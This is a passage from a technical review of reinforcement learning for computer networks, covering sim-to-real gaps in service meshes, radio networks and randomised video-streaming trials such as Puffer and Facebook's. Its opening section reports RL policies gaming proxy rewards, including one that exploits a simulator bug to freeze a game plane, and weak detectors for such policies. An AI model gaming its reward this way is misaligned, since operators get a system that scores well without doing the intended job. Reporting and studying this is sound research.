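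Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the intended reward. In one Riverraid task, longer training raised both rewards at first, but then the intended reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

Larger networks did no such harm with the other four proxies, so an imperfect formula doesn't always fail. One of these proxies rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, and the larger networks survived longer and so also collected more points. But some policies earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while time kept running. This bug would have been easy to overlook in a table of scores.

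Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones and found that most correlated positively with the intended reward, even in policies that had learned to exploit them. The exception was average speed in the on-ramp task, which correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues reported a positive correlation for the same two quantities, but they used a model of ordinary human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues sampled policies in training. An engineer who checks a proxy against records from the existing service is also sampling ordinary behaviour, and may well find a reassuring correlation that will disappear during training.

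Pan and colleagues tested whether an operator could detect a bad policy without knowing the intended reward. Several detectors measured how far a new policy's actions departed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every reported detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one author labelled them all.

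Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed the main finding when their unpenalised policies collapsed in the same simulators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* went on to train policies against the worst reward that still has a given correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the resulting guarantee is

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

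In the earlier example, with r = 0.9 and χ² = 1.78, this bound and the one from Laidlaw and colleagues both guarantee an improvement once the proxy gain passes 0.58. At a proxy gain of 1, the newer bound guarantees an improvement of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for the older one. Across five simulated environments, the method beat the older penalty on worst-case reward. It offers no protection in situations the base policy never visited, because the correlation doesn't limit the reward there.

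These experiments all use formulas to represent drivers, patients and the "true" reward. They show that optimising a plausible proxy can ruin the intended result in simulation, but they can't show how often this happens in real use.

### A server cluster with a learned simulator

Shahab Samani and Stadler measured the gap between simulated and real results for a policy designed to maximise throughput under a limit on delay. In *Dynamically meeting performance objectives for multiple services on a service mesh* (2022), they ran two small database services on a cluster of ten servers, using a service mesh, the software layer that passes requests between the programs that make up an online service. Every five seconds, the policy chose how to divide requests between two processing nodes and what share to refuse. In the simplest scenario, the reward was each service's throughput multiplied by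 a factor that shrinks as response times rise above a limit.

To build the simulator, they ran the cluster for 45,343 steps with random loads and actions. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict response times from the load and the action. They trained the policy against these predictions and moved it to the cluster. *A Framework for dynamically meeting performance objectives on a service mesh* (Shahab Samani and Stadler, 2023) adds a scenario with a computing service, in which the policy also sets the number of processor cores.

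The score is the policy's reward divided by the best available reward, so 1 is ideal. The policies trained on a load that jumped at random and had never met the smooth, wave-like load. The 2023 results were:

| Objective | Random load, simulator | Random load, testbed | Wave-like load, simulator | Wave-like load, testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most total throughput | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
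| One service worth five times the other | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Favour one service, protect the other | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Lowest cost | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

On the unfamiliar load, performance fell by an average of 0.11 from the simulator to the testbed in the first three scenarios, and by about 0.10 with the fourth included. It fell more on the familiar load, by about 0.14, even though the policy had been trained on that load. Selection by error would produce this pattern, because training had fitted the policy to the simulator's predictions for the familiar load, including their errors. Shahab Samani and Stadler suggest a mixture of model error, incomplete training and coarse actions, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

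In return, the simulator saved much time. The paper puts tuning and training at 2,499 hours on the testbed, more than 100 days, compared with about one hour in the simulator. Adding 28 hours for measurements to the simulator time gives the reported speed-up factor of 86. That figure assumes 20,000 measurements, but 45,343 steps of five seconds take 63 hours, which would reduce the factor to about 39. The trade-off still looks good, especially since a random policy scored below 0.59 on the testbed.

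The loss of 0.11 is uncertain because the "best available reward" used to calculate it comes from the same learned model. In 2022, some testbed scores exceeded 1 because the model had got the best reward wrong. If the model often underestimates what the cluster can do, the real loss is larger.

The set-up also favoured close agreement between the simulator and the testbed. Shahab Samani and Stadler made sure no other jobs were running on the cluster, which removed external interference. They also set the discount factor to zero, so the policy was optimised only for the immediate reward and errors couldn't build up over a run as they do in the simulation lemma. This was reasonable because response times in one step did not depend on those in the step before. A video buffer or a long queue carries over from step to step, so an equally accurate model could produce a larger gap in systems that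 have them.

### Radio networks and fitted simulators

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects devices to base stations. Le and Nikaein (2023), in *RAN simulator is not what you need*, studied wireless networks for factories, where machines need predictable connections. They found that simulators handle packets differently from real RAN software, and that the difference causes noticeable losses in service quality. Their alternative, Twin5G, trains the policy on the real software in an emulator. In one example, it improved service quality by 16% and predictability by 19% over policies from a simulator and from standard RL. The paper is a short conference demonstration of a single task, so these percentages are a weak guide to other networks.

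Another approach is to keep the simulator and adjust its parameters until its output matches measurements. Liu, Choi and Han (2022) did this in *Atlas* for network slicing, in which an operator divides one physical network into virtual networks with separate performance guarantees. Their testbed had a 4G base station, a smartphone one metre from the antenna, and a server that analysed video frames from the phone and returned the results.

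Before any fitting, the average ping delay was nearly the same in the simulator (34 ms) and on the testbed (34.6 ms). But the application's average latency was 25% higher on the testbed, and uplink packet errors were more than twice as frequent. Ping is a common test of a simulator's accuracy, but used alone it would have missed both differences.

Liu and colleagues compared the whole distribution of latencies using the KL divergence,

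KL = Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/q(x)]

where p is the measured distribution and q the simulated one. It is zero when the two match. They searched over seven parameters, such as radio noise and extra server delay, with a penalty for moving far from the original values. This lowered the divergence from 1.38 to 0.26, a reduction of 81.2%.

They fitted the parameters with one user's traffic and then tested them with up to four. The paper's wording is that the discrepancy "is reduced to" 81.2%, 56.7%, 43.6% and 61.6% for one to four users. The first number must be the reduction, since 0.26 is only 18.8% of 1.38, and the rest presumably follow suit. On that reading, the share of the original discrepancy that remained was:

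| Emulated users | 1 (used for fitting) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy remaining | 18.8% | 43.3% | 56.4% | 38.4% |

The fit therefore carried over only partly to other loads, and it didn't establish what was wrong with the simulator. A different search method reached a divergence of 0.31 with nearly three times as much extra server delay (6.0 ms instead of 2.2 ms) and about twice as much loading time on the phone. Parameter values that fit the measurements almost equally well can imply different causes, and may give different predictions once the policy changes something.

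Liu and colleagues optimised a policy in the fitted simulator to use as few resources as possible while keeping latency within 300 ms at least 90% of the time. In the simulator, the policy kept latency within the limit 90.5% of the time with about 20% of the resources. On the testbed, it did so only 65% of the time. The optimiser had left almost no margin above the target, much like the one that chose a server capacity of 100 in the queue example, so a fairly small error in latency can push many frames past the limit.

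Atlas then continued learning on the testbed. It kept the simulator's prediction and trained a second model only on the difference between simulated and measured quality, which takes less data than learning everything from scratch. Over 100 live trials, quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.077 below that of the best policy found.

Two members of the same team returned to the problem in *Learn to Augment Network Simulators Towards Digital Network Twins* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). On a similar testbed, the gap varied widely across nearly 2,500 combinations of settings and traffic. They therefore trained a neural network to predict a separate correction for each combination, and chose new measurements where they expected a large gap for a low cost. This removed more than 92% of the gap. But a correction can depend only on what the operator records, and the researchers note that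 an operator may be unable to observe factors such as momentary changes in the radio channel and the effect of heat on radio hardware.

### Training under varied conditions

In domain randomisation, engineers train a policy in many inaccurate simulators instead of fitting one accurate one. They set the simulator's uncertain properties at random and train the policy to maximise its average reward across all the settings. They hope that reality will resemble some of the conditions the policy has trained in. Pensieve's large collection of network traces served a similar purpose.

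Purves and Liò (2026), in *CALF*, applied the idea to delays in the control loop. Their main task was CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. This reward doesn't measure throughput, so the experiment shows how a poor network affects a policy rather than how well a policy manages a network. The pole was simulated even in the hardware tests, where the simulation ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and the policy ran on a desktop machine. The two exchanged messages over a real connection.

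Purves and Liò trained one set of policies with instant communication and another with a fixed delay of 50 ms. A third set trained with a random delay of about 30 ms, give or take 10 ms, and a 2% chance of losing each message. For the hardest test they added artificial interference to real Wi-Fi, which raised the delay to about 80 ms, give or take 40 ms, and message loss to 10%. The average scores over ten training runs were:

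| Training conditions | Clean simulator | Simulated Wi-Fi | Ethernet | Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant communication | 495 | 310 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Fixed delay | 482 | 468 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Random delay and loss | 476 | 472 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Training with random delay and loss lowered the score by 19 points in the clean simulator but raised it by 286 points on degraded Wi-Fi, recovering about 70% of what the ordinary policy had lost there. The second task was to find a key and open a door in a grid of rooms. The success rate of ordinary policies fell from 94% to 44%, and the varied training raised the 44% to 74%.

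Oddly, the ordinary policy scored lower over Ethernet, which had a delay of about 2 ms and lost no messages, than on simulated Wi-Fi with a 30 ms delay. Splitting the task between two computers probably hurt the policy in some way besides delay and message loss that the simulated network didn't include.

A further experiment left factors out of the training conditions. On degraded Wi-Fi, policies trained only with lost messages scored 308 and those trained only with variable delay scored 315, compared with 378 for the full mixture. Training with a single disturbance still gave about three-quarters of the full mixture's benefit. This makes sense because late and lost messages both leave the policy acting on old information.

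Purves and Liò offer thin evidence for their conclusion that variable delay and loss do more harm than constant delay. Policies trained with a fixed 50 ms delay scored 275 in this experiment but 218 in the main one, and that 57-point difference is larger than the 40-point difference between fixed and variable delay.

Such a benefit is less likely when the missing factor works differently from those varied in training. Training with random delays does little to prepare a policy for rival downloads that react to it. Randomising the strength of a rival download also does little if its rate is still fixed in advance. The engineer has to anticipate the reaction and include it in the simulation.

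Even a factor on the list can fail to influence the policy if it is too rare. Suppose severe congestion occurs in 2% of training runs. A policy that ignores congestion loses 10 points in each of those runs, while a cautious policy loses 0.5 points in each of the remaining runs. The average loss is 0.2 points for the first policy and 0.49 for the cautious one, so training favours ignoring congestion. That may be the right choice if the frequencies and penalties are accurate, but engineers often choose the ranges by judgement.

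### Hardware without ordinary users

Testbeds use real software and radio equipment instead of guesses about how they behave, but they still need a substitute for people. In Atlas, the "four users" were one phone sending more frames at once. Liu and colleagues also connected extra users who generated YouTube traffic, and the application's latency barely changed because the slice had reserved resources. This is evidence that isolation works in their prototype, but it doesn't show how competing traffic would affect a service without reserved resources.

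In the service-mesh experiments, a program generated the same load whatever the policy did. If 20 new requests arrive each second and the policy refuses 20% of them, the testbed's servers process 16 a second. If users instead retried every refused request until it succeeded, the total number of attempts per second, x, would satisfy x = 20 + 0.2x and rise to 25. The servers would accept 80% of those, which is 20 a second, so the refusals would not reduce the work and would make some users wait longer.

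Real users fall somewhere between giving up immediately and retrying forever. An engineer could easily add retries to the load generator, but would need to know how many users retry and how soon. Running real software also doesn't guarantee good results with the public. Yan and colleagues trained one version of their streaming algorithm, Fugu, in emulation and another on data from the live service, and found that the emulation-trained version did much worse with real viewers.

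## Randomised trials with real viewers

A trial with the public includes what simulators and testbeds leave out, such as viewers who change channel, households that share a connection, and networks that nobody has recorded. Yan and colleagues ran their trial on Puffer, a free website they built at Stanford University to stream six American television channels live. They could offer popular programmes because US law lets non-profit organisations retransmit broadcast television without charge. They recruited viewers through advertisements, paid tasks and press coverage.

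### How Puffer compares algorithms

Each time someone opened the player, Puffer picked an ABR algorithm at random and used it for the whole visit, even if the viewer changed channels. Viewers didn't know which algorithm they had. Random assignment gives every algorithm, on average, the same mix of fast and slow connections and patient and impatient viewers, so any difference in results comes from the algorithm or chance.

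The primary analysis covers about eight months of 2019 and includes 637,189 streams (a new stream starts whenever the viewer changes channel) and 13.1 years of viewing. Yan and colleagues excluded streams that played for less than four seconds, many of which were probably people flicking through channels. These were almost 57% of the streams that the five algorithms served. Dropping data after random assignment can bias a trial, for example if one algorithm drives more people away in the first few seconds. Here the excluded share was between 56.0% and 57.3% for every algorithm, so any such bias is probably small.

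The simplest algorithm was buffer-based control (BBA), which allows larger chunks as the buffer fills. Two others, MPC and RobustMPC, used model predictive control. MPC forecasts throughput from the last five chunks, finds the sequence of upcoming chunks that would score best, requests the first chunk in it, and then plans again. RobustMPC does the same with a more cautious forecast. The last two were Pensieve and Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed themselves.

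Picture quality was measured with SSIM, a score for how closely the compressed picture matches the original, expressed in decibels (dB). A score 10 dB higher means the picture falls short of a perfect match by one-tenth as much.

| Algorithm | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled (%) | Average visit (minutes) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |
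| MPC | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |

Researchers had often used BBA as a baseline and reported that their new algorithms beat it. On Puffer, only Fugu both stalled less than BBA and gave better pictures. MPC gave slightly better pictures but stalled more, while RobustMPC and Pensieve stalled less but gave worse pictures.

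Yan and colleagues also repeated the older kind of test, in which automated browsers played a ten-minute clip over more than 15 hours of replayed broadband recordings. In this emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture quality. The algorithms ranked differently with real viewers, and the advantage over BBA that the emulated results suggested did not appear in the public trial.

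### Pensieve's bitrate and its pictures

Pensieve's training rewarded bitrate as a proxy for picture quality. On Puffer, it had the second-highest average bitrate of the five, behind BBA, but its picture quality ranked fourth, 0.30 dB below BBA's.

Variable-bitrate encoding explains part of this. An encoder uses few bits for a newsreader at a desk and many for a football match, even within a stream with a single nominal bitrate. Pensieve used only each stream's average bitrate. It could therefore request the largest version of a scene that would have looked almost the same in a smaller one, leaving less video in the buffer when a scene that needed more bits arrived. The other four algorithms had the SSIM of every available version of each upcoming chunk.

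Pensieve's picture quality was only 0.30 dB lower than BBA's, which puts it about 7% further from a perfect match. Yan (2020), in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, judges that viewers would be unlikely to notice even the 0.63 dB difference between Fugu and RobustMPC in any single chunk. Pensieve also stalled slightly less than BBA, although that difference is within the margin of error. The trial therefore gives no reason to call Pensieve a bad algorithm, but it does contradict the claim that Pensieve clearly outperforms simpler ones.

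Yan and colleagues went to some trouble to give Pensieve a fair test. They asked its designers for advice, trained six versions for longer than usual, tried them on a few real networks and deployed the best. They also changed the code so that Pensieve didn't expect the video to end before the viewer left. Even so, they list several reasons why it may have done worse than in its original evaluation:

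- It had less information than its rivals, because they could not adapt it to use SSIM.
- They had to use a version that handles many videos, whereas its designers had mostly trained and tested it on one.
- Its training recordings came from American home broadband and Norwegian transport, and the broadband speeds differed markedly from those on Puffer.

The last of these was the easiest to test. In January 2020, Yan and colleagues trained another Pensieve on recordings of real Puffer visits and ran it against the original, BBA and Fugu for a month, over 244,028 streams. The new version did better than the original but significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

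They concluded that representative data are not enough for a policy trained in simulation. Retraining had corrected the simulator's inputs but not how it responded to the player, and the reward still counted bitrate. The result shows that something other than the choice of recordings held Pensieve back. It could have been either of these faults or the missing information about upcoming chunks.

### Fugu and learning from live data

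Fugu uses ordinary MPC for most of the decision and a neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. The server measures the actual time within seconds, whichever algorithm requested the chunk, so every visit to Puffer supplies training examples and Fugu doesn't need a simulator for training.

The network's inputs are the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and measurements that TCP keeps about the connection, such as the delay and the amount of data in transit. Its output is a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to more than 9.75 seconds. The controller then plans five chunks ahead, about ten seconds of video, to maximise the expected total of

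Q − |Q − Q_prev| − 100 × max(T − B, 0)

where Q is the chunk's SSIM in decibels, Q_prev is that of the chunk before, T is the download time and B is the number of seconds in the buffer. One second of stalling costs as much as 100 dB of picture quality, so the controller will accept only a very small risk of it.

Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, a large chunk has a quality of 17 dB and a small one has 15 dB. The large chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 2 seconds and a 10% chance of taking 3.5 seconds, so its expected stall is 0.05 seconds. Ignoring the penalty for changes in quality, this stall takes 5 points off its score and leaves 12, so the small chunk is the better choice. If the predictor gave only the most likely time, 2 seconds, the expected stall would be zero and the large chunk would score higher.

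When Yan and colleagues tried such a predictor on Puffer, stalls rose fivefold. Replacing the neural network with a linear model raised them by a factor of 2.5. The first test had only 39 days of viewing, which would be far too little to detect a modest difference, but a fivefold increase is harder to attribute to chance.

In early 2019, Yan and colleagues compared the emulation-trained version of Fugu with other algorithms over 44,326 streams, and it performed far worse than all of them. This is probably the trial's strongest evidence about simulated training, because the two versions of Fugu had the same controller and objective and differed only in the source of the predictor's training data. The emulator gave every connection a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and a capacity that followed a recording. Real connections differ widely in delay, so the predictor had to interpret TCP measurements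 unlike those it had trained on.

Live training data needn't be very recent. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data and compared it with versions unchanged since February, March, April or May 2019. Over 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even against versions up to 11 months old. They suggest that Puffer's audience may have changed little, or that a predictor gains nothing from newer data once it has seen enough. They still expected old versions to become outdated eventually.

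*Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in Fugu's approach: planning requires a forecast for every chunk size in every condition, but logs contain few examples of sizes that algorithms rarely choose. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a plan, as they do over a simulated run.

### Why viewers stayed longer

Viewers with Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer than those with the other algorithms. Better video may not explain this, since visit length didn't closely follow video quality among the other algorithms. MPC had the second-best pictures and the second-steadiest quality, yet the shortest visits. RobustMPC stalled least but had the second-shortest visits, while BBA had the least steady quality and the second-longest visits. Each average visit length has a margin of error of 0.8 or 0.9 minutes, so some of this order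 may be chance.

All of Fugu's advantage came from visits longer than three hours, about 4% of the total. Below three hours, the distributions were nearly identical. Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect.

This makes it hard to add viewers' reactions to a simulator. A rule such as "each stall makes 2% of viewers leave" would not reproduce the pattern, and a trial that records only when people left can't show why they left. The pattern also makes it hard to predict how much longer people will watch when the measured score improves by a known amount.

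### How much viewing a comparison takes

Stalls are rare and unevenly spread, so trials like this need a lot of viewing data. Only 24,328 of the 637,189 streams stalled, and viewing times vary enormously. Two groups of viewers with identical algorithms can therefore have noticeably different stall rates. Yan and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly drawing simulated sets of streams from their data and recording how much the result varied. Even with about two and a half years of viewing per algorithm, the 95% margin on the stall rate was between ±13% and ±21% of its value.

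Such margins shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving one takes four times as much viewing. After its first month, the trial had 169 days of viewing, or 34 days per algorithm. By the square-root rule, the margin was then about ±90%. Yan plots the results after a day, a week, a month and eight months, and warns that any benefit reported from too little data may be pure noise. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 3% to 25%, based on replayed recordings or real tests lasting hours or days.

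Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two stream-years (years of continuous viewing) to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. If performance here means the stall rate, that estimate looks optimistic given their own margins of error. With 2.5 stream-years per algorithm, each margin is ±17%. Two independent margins of that size combine to about ±24% on the difference, so such a trial would often miss a 15% improvement. Reducing the combined margin to ±15% would take more than six stream-years per algorithm.

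Puffer collected about 60 days of viewing per day, so it took 12 days to collect two stream-years. YouTube has more than 60 million streams running at any time, according to Yan and colleagues, so it collects the same amount in about one second. A large company can therefore run comparisons that a university can't, although it may still need to consider who its viewers are and whether they resemble those of other services.

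The same arithmetic explains much of the appeal of simulators. Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes a small change to a policy and measures the effect on the reward. If detecting one change of 15% takes years of viewing, learning directly from viewers is far too slow on a site of Puffer's size. A simulator removes most of the noise by running two policies over the same recording, but it adds a systematic error from whatever the recordings omit, and running more simulations will not reveal how large that error is.

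### Facebook's trial

Two of Pensieve's three designers worked with Facebook on a much larger test. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes ABRL, a policy trained in a simulator much like Pensieve's but with more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's viewers.

Each simulated session ended where the recording of the real one did. This gave the simulator a realistic range of viewing times, but the policy couldn't affect them. The simulated viewer would have watched just as much of the recording even if a policy had stalled twice as often as the original player.

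Mao and colleagues searched for the weights in the reward instead of setting them by hand. They trained a policy for each of 64 initial sets of weights, measured its bitrate and stalls on unseen recordings, and used the results to propose better sets. They sought the highest bitrate among policies whose stalls were no more than 5% worse than those of Facebook's existing algorithm. For the live trial, they chose policies from the region with the largest reduction in stalls.

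The rule they deployed was simpler than the policy they had trained. The neural network's choices turned out to be nearly linear, so Mao and colleagues replaced it with

target size = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer + c

and had the player choose the largest version below the target. Engineers could read and check this rule, at a price. In simulation it had 0.8% more stalls than the network on average, and 8.9% more at the 95th percentile. Training a linear rule directly, without the network, gave worse results than Facebook's existing algorithm.

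In a week-long trial with more than 30 million video sessions, the rule raised average bitrate by 1.6%, reduced stalls by 0.4% and increased viewing time by 0.2%. On connections below 500 kilobits per second, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%. The bitrate gain was clear on every day of the week, but the overall change in stalls was not, and Yan and colleagues regard that change as within statistical noise.

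These gains are much smaller than the 12% to 25% that Pensieve's designers had reported, but the two sets of figures are too different for their ratio to measure a sim-to-real gap. The earlier figures were for a combined score, mostly on unstable connections, and compared Pensieve with published algorithms. Facebook's viewers mainly used well-connected computers, and the competitor was a rule that Facebook's engineers had already tuned for the service. The larger gains on slow connections support Mao and colleagues' view that most sessions left little room for improvement.

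The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can produce a small but real improvement in service. It provides less evidence about what viewers saw, because it again measured quality by bitrate. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated buffer behaves differently from a real one. They thought that for a simple rule with the same few inputs, tuning the parameters directly was more practical than reinforcement learning.

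Neither trial measured the effect on other people's traffic, unless those people were also in the trial. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time across the United States, so they would rarely have slowed each other down. On a service with millions of viewers, two neighbours could easily share a congested link while using different algorithms, and a trial would then count bandwidth that one algorithm took from the other as a gain.

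### A simulation-trained policy that beat Fugu

In 2020 Yan suspected that standard reinforcement learning was not yet feasible for choosing bitrates on the real Internet. Patel and colleagues have since produced strong evidence against this, using Puffer itself.

They started from the observation that a policy learns very little from most recordings. Among Puffer's recordings from April and May 2021, fewer than 6.5% had an average throughput below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. On nearly all the others, requesting that video is usually right. Training on randomly chosen recordings therefore includes few of the slow connections that cause most stalls.

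Their remedy, Plume, changes how often each recording comes up in training. It computes statistics for every recording, such as average throughput and variability, and groups similar recordings. In its simpler form, it then samples every group equally often, regardless of size. If 95% of recordings fall in a fast group and 5% in a slow one, the slow group's share of training rises from 5% to 50%.

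In the earlier example, severe congestion occurred in only 2% of training runs, which was too rare to make caution worthwhile. If it occurs in half of them, the policy that ignores congestion loses 5 points on average and the cautious one loses 0.25, so training favours caution. A single fixed rule that is more cautious would perform worse on ordinary connections. A neural network can probably avoid most of that drop in performance by detecting which kind of connection it has.

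Patel and colleagues used Plume to train a policy called Gelato on 40,000 recordings. Unlike Pensieve, Gelato had a reward based on SSIM, with the same weights as Fugu's, and its inputs included the size and SSIM of upcoming chunks. They ran it on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison totalling 58.9 years of viewing. Gelato stalled 81% less than BBA, with picture quality 0.15 dB higher, and 78% less than Fugu, with picture quality 0.12 dB higher. It also stalled 75% less than CausalSim, an older rule that other researchers had retuned with a simulator designed to correct bias in Puffer's recordings. Patel and colleagues describe Gelato as the first algorithm on Puffer with statistically significant improvements in both stalls and picture quality.

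The Fugu in this comparison was the February 2019 version, more than three years old when the trial began. BBA involves no training that could become outdated, so the 81% measured against it is the more reliable figure. Gelato's quality also changed more from chunk to chunk than Fugu's (0.77 against 0.53 dB). Patel and colleagues trained four versions of Gelato from different random starting points and deployed the best one, but this selection doesn't inflate the live result because the year on Puffer was a new measurement.

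Plume accounts for only part of the gain. Gelato trained on randomly chosen recordings stalled 45% less than CausalSim, which works out to roughly half as much as Fugu. Plume's balanced sampling then cut the remaining stalls by more than half.

Gelato's simulator still replayed recordings. Patel and colleagues write that Plume changes which recordings the simulator plays, not how it simulates them, so it does nothing to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Training in a simulator with unrealistic responses evidently did not prevent Gelato from doing very well with Puffer's viewers. Those responses are therefore a less convincing explanation for Pensieve's result, and Pensieve's bitrate reward, lack of information about upcoming chunks and limited practice on slow connections are more plausible ones. Gelato differs from the retrained Pensieve in all three and in the design of its neural network, so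 comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most.

### Viewers outside the United States

Success on Puffer might not carry over to other services. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) note that Puffer has a single server at Stanford and only American viewers. They also suspect survivorship bias, where people with poor connections give up on the site and leave an audience that is easy to serve. As evidence, they report that the stall rate of an unchanged Fugu fell by roughly half between February 2019 and February 2025. That fits their explanation, but American home connections also became faster over that period, which would have reduced stalls even with the same audience.

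Hoffman and colleagues' alternative, ABR-Arena, uses cloud servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and paid viewers recruited through a crowdsourcing website. As on Puffer, each session uses a randomly assigned algorithm. They tested BBA, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and both versions of Gelato, which run on Puffer as Maguro (with Plume) and Unagi (with random sampling).

Maguro and Unagi were still ahead of Fugu on Puffer in March 2025, in data covering 23,236 hours of viewing. The order reversed on ABR-Arena's servers, where Maguro's stall rate was 277% higher than Fugu's and Unagi's was 265% higher. Maguro and Unagi each spent more than 3% of the time stalled in São Paulo. BBA, which had come last on Puffer, matched Fugu's stall rate but had worse picture quality.

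If these differences hold up, they are a serious warning about policies that learn whole decisions from one service's recordings. Fugu coped much better even though its predictor also learned only from Puffer, perhaps because its controller still explicitly accounts for the risk of a stall when conditions are unfamiliar.

The data are thin, however. ABR-Arena collected 510 hours of viewing for four algorithms in four places. Only 20 of those hours came from Mumbai, roughly five per algorithm. The overall reversal is probably not just chance, because detecting a fourfold difference takes far less data than detecting a 15% one, and stalls were much more common in ABR-Arena than on Puffer. The results for individual cities are much less certain.

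Session length changed as well as geography. The average session lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds, compared with visits of about half an hour in Puffer's original trial. A player starts with an empty buffer, so short sessions give much more weight to the first few chunks, and a policy that takes risks early would look worse. Hoffman and colleagues also averaged the results by session, whereas Yan and colleagues divided total stalled time by total viewing time, which gives long visits more weight. All four algorithms stalled more on the Ohio server than on Puffer, even though both servers are in the United States.

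Paying people to watch removes survivorship bias because they stay whatever the video looks like. It also means that ABR-Arena can measure stalls and picture quality but not whether viewers would have kept watching without pay. Longer sessions with unpaid viewers in São Paulo would help separate the effect of the network from the effect of the set-up.

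## Replayed recordings and the bias they carry

Trials with the public are slow, so researchers usually compare policies on replayed recordings first. The comparison is valid only if the new policy would not have changed the recorded conditions. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exogenous trace assumption. "Exogenous" means that factors outside the simulated part of the system determine the recorded quantity.

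A record of outdoor temperatures satisfies the assumption for a policy that controls a data centre's cooling, because the policy can't change the weather. Throughput does not satisfy it for a video player because, as in the slow-start example, a small chunk may finish before the connection reaches full speed. In Puffer's data, Alomar and colleagues found clearly different throughputs for viewers assigned BBA and viewers assigned BOLA2, one of two versions of the BOLA rule. Random assignment had given the algorithms similar mixes of connections, so the algorithms probably caused most of that difference.

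Researchers still replay throughput recordings. The experiments in *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) use ten-minute recordings from Starlink's satellite network, with one throughput value per second. *ReForge* (2026) describes a simulator that replays many sessions at once on a graphics processor.

### From a wrong speed to a wrong stall

The replay simulator that Alomar and colleagues used for comparison updates the buffer after each chunk with

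b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T

where b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer before the download, s is the size of the chunk, c is the recorded throughput and T is the chunk's playing time.

Suppose the recording comes from a policy that requested small chunks and got 2 Mbit/s. A new policy has 4 seconds of video in the buffer and requests a larger chunk of 8 Mbit, which plays for 2 seconds. In the replay, the download takes 8/2 = 4 seconds, so the buffer reaches zero just as the chunk arrives, leaving 2 seconds of video. If the larger chunk would really have downloaded at 4 Mbit/s, the download would have taken 2 seconds and the buffer would have ended at 4 seconds.

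The mistake then carries over to the next chunk. If the policy requests another 8 Mbit chunk, the replay starts with a 2-second buffer and predicts a 2-second stall, as it does for every 8 Mbit chunk after that. On the real connection, the buffer would stay at 4 seconds and the video would never stall.

In this example the replay underrates the new policy because the recording came from lighter traffic. Recordings of heavier traffic can cause the opposite error. To record a mobile network for Mahimahi, the emulator that Pensieve's designers used, researchers flood the connection with as much data as it will carry. Sentosa, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) found in *CellReplay* that this overstates the data rate lighter traffic would get. On one American operator's 5G network, a run of 100 back-to-back packets arrived at 2.6 times the rate of a run of 10. They suspect that the network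 gives a device more radio capacity once it has a lot of data waiting. Mahimahi also misses some variation in delay, and its page-loading times were consistently too short, by about 17% on average.

Wan, Xie and Jamieson (2026), in *CellTwin*, show how this bias can affect a video player. They streamed video over a live 5G network while a large download competed for the same capacity. To make the recording, they replaced the player with a program that sent data as fast as possible, which got about half of the capacity. In the replay, the video player had that half available and settled on 4K video at 15 Mbit/s. On the live network, the player paused between chunks, so it seldom had much data waiting at the base station. The base station therefore gave most of the capacity to the competing download, and the player chose a much lower bitrate, which kept its queue short and its share small.

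The comparison took place late at night, when few other people were using the network, so it shows the mechanism but not how often it matters. In a second case, a sender using the Copa congestion-control algorithm reached only 15 Mbit/s on a live network that could give one user 270 Mbit/s. Replay overstated Copa's throughput about fourfold.

### Separating the connection from the policy

Correcting a recording requires knowing what the connection could have done, which the recording doesn't contain. Alomar and colleagues write throughput as the result of two causes:

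m = F(a, u)

Here m is the throughput of a chunk, a is the bitrate that the policy chose, and u is the hidden conditions, such as the capacity of the slowest link. The method replaces the exogenous trace assumption with a weaker one, that the policy doesn't affect u. If u can be worked out from a recorded chunk, putting a different bitrate into F gives the throughput that bitrate would have produced.

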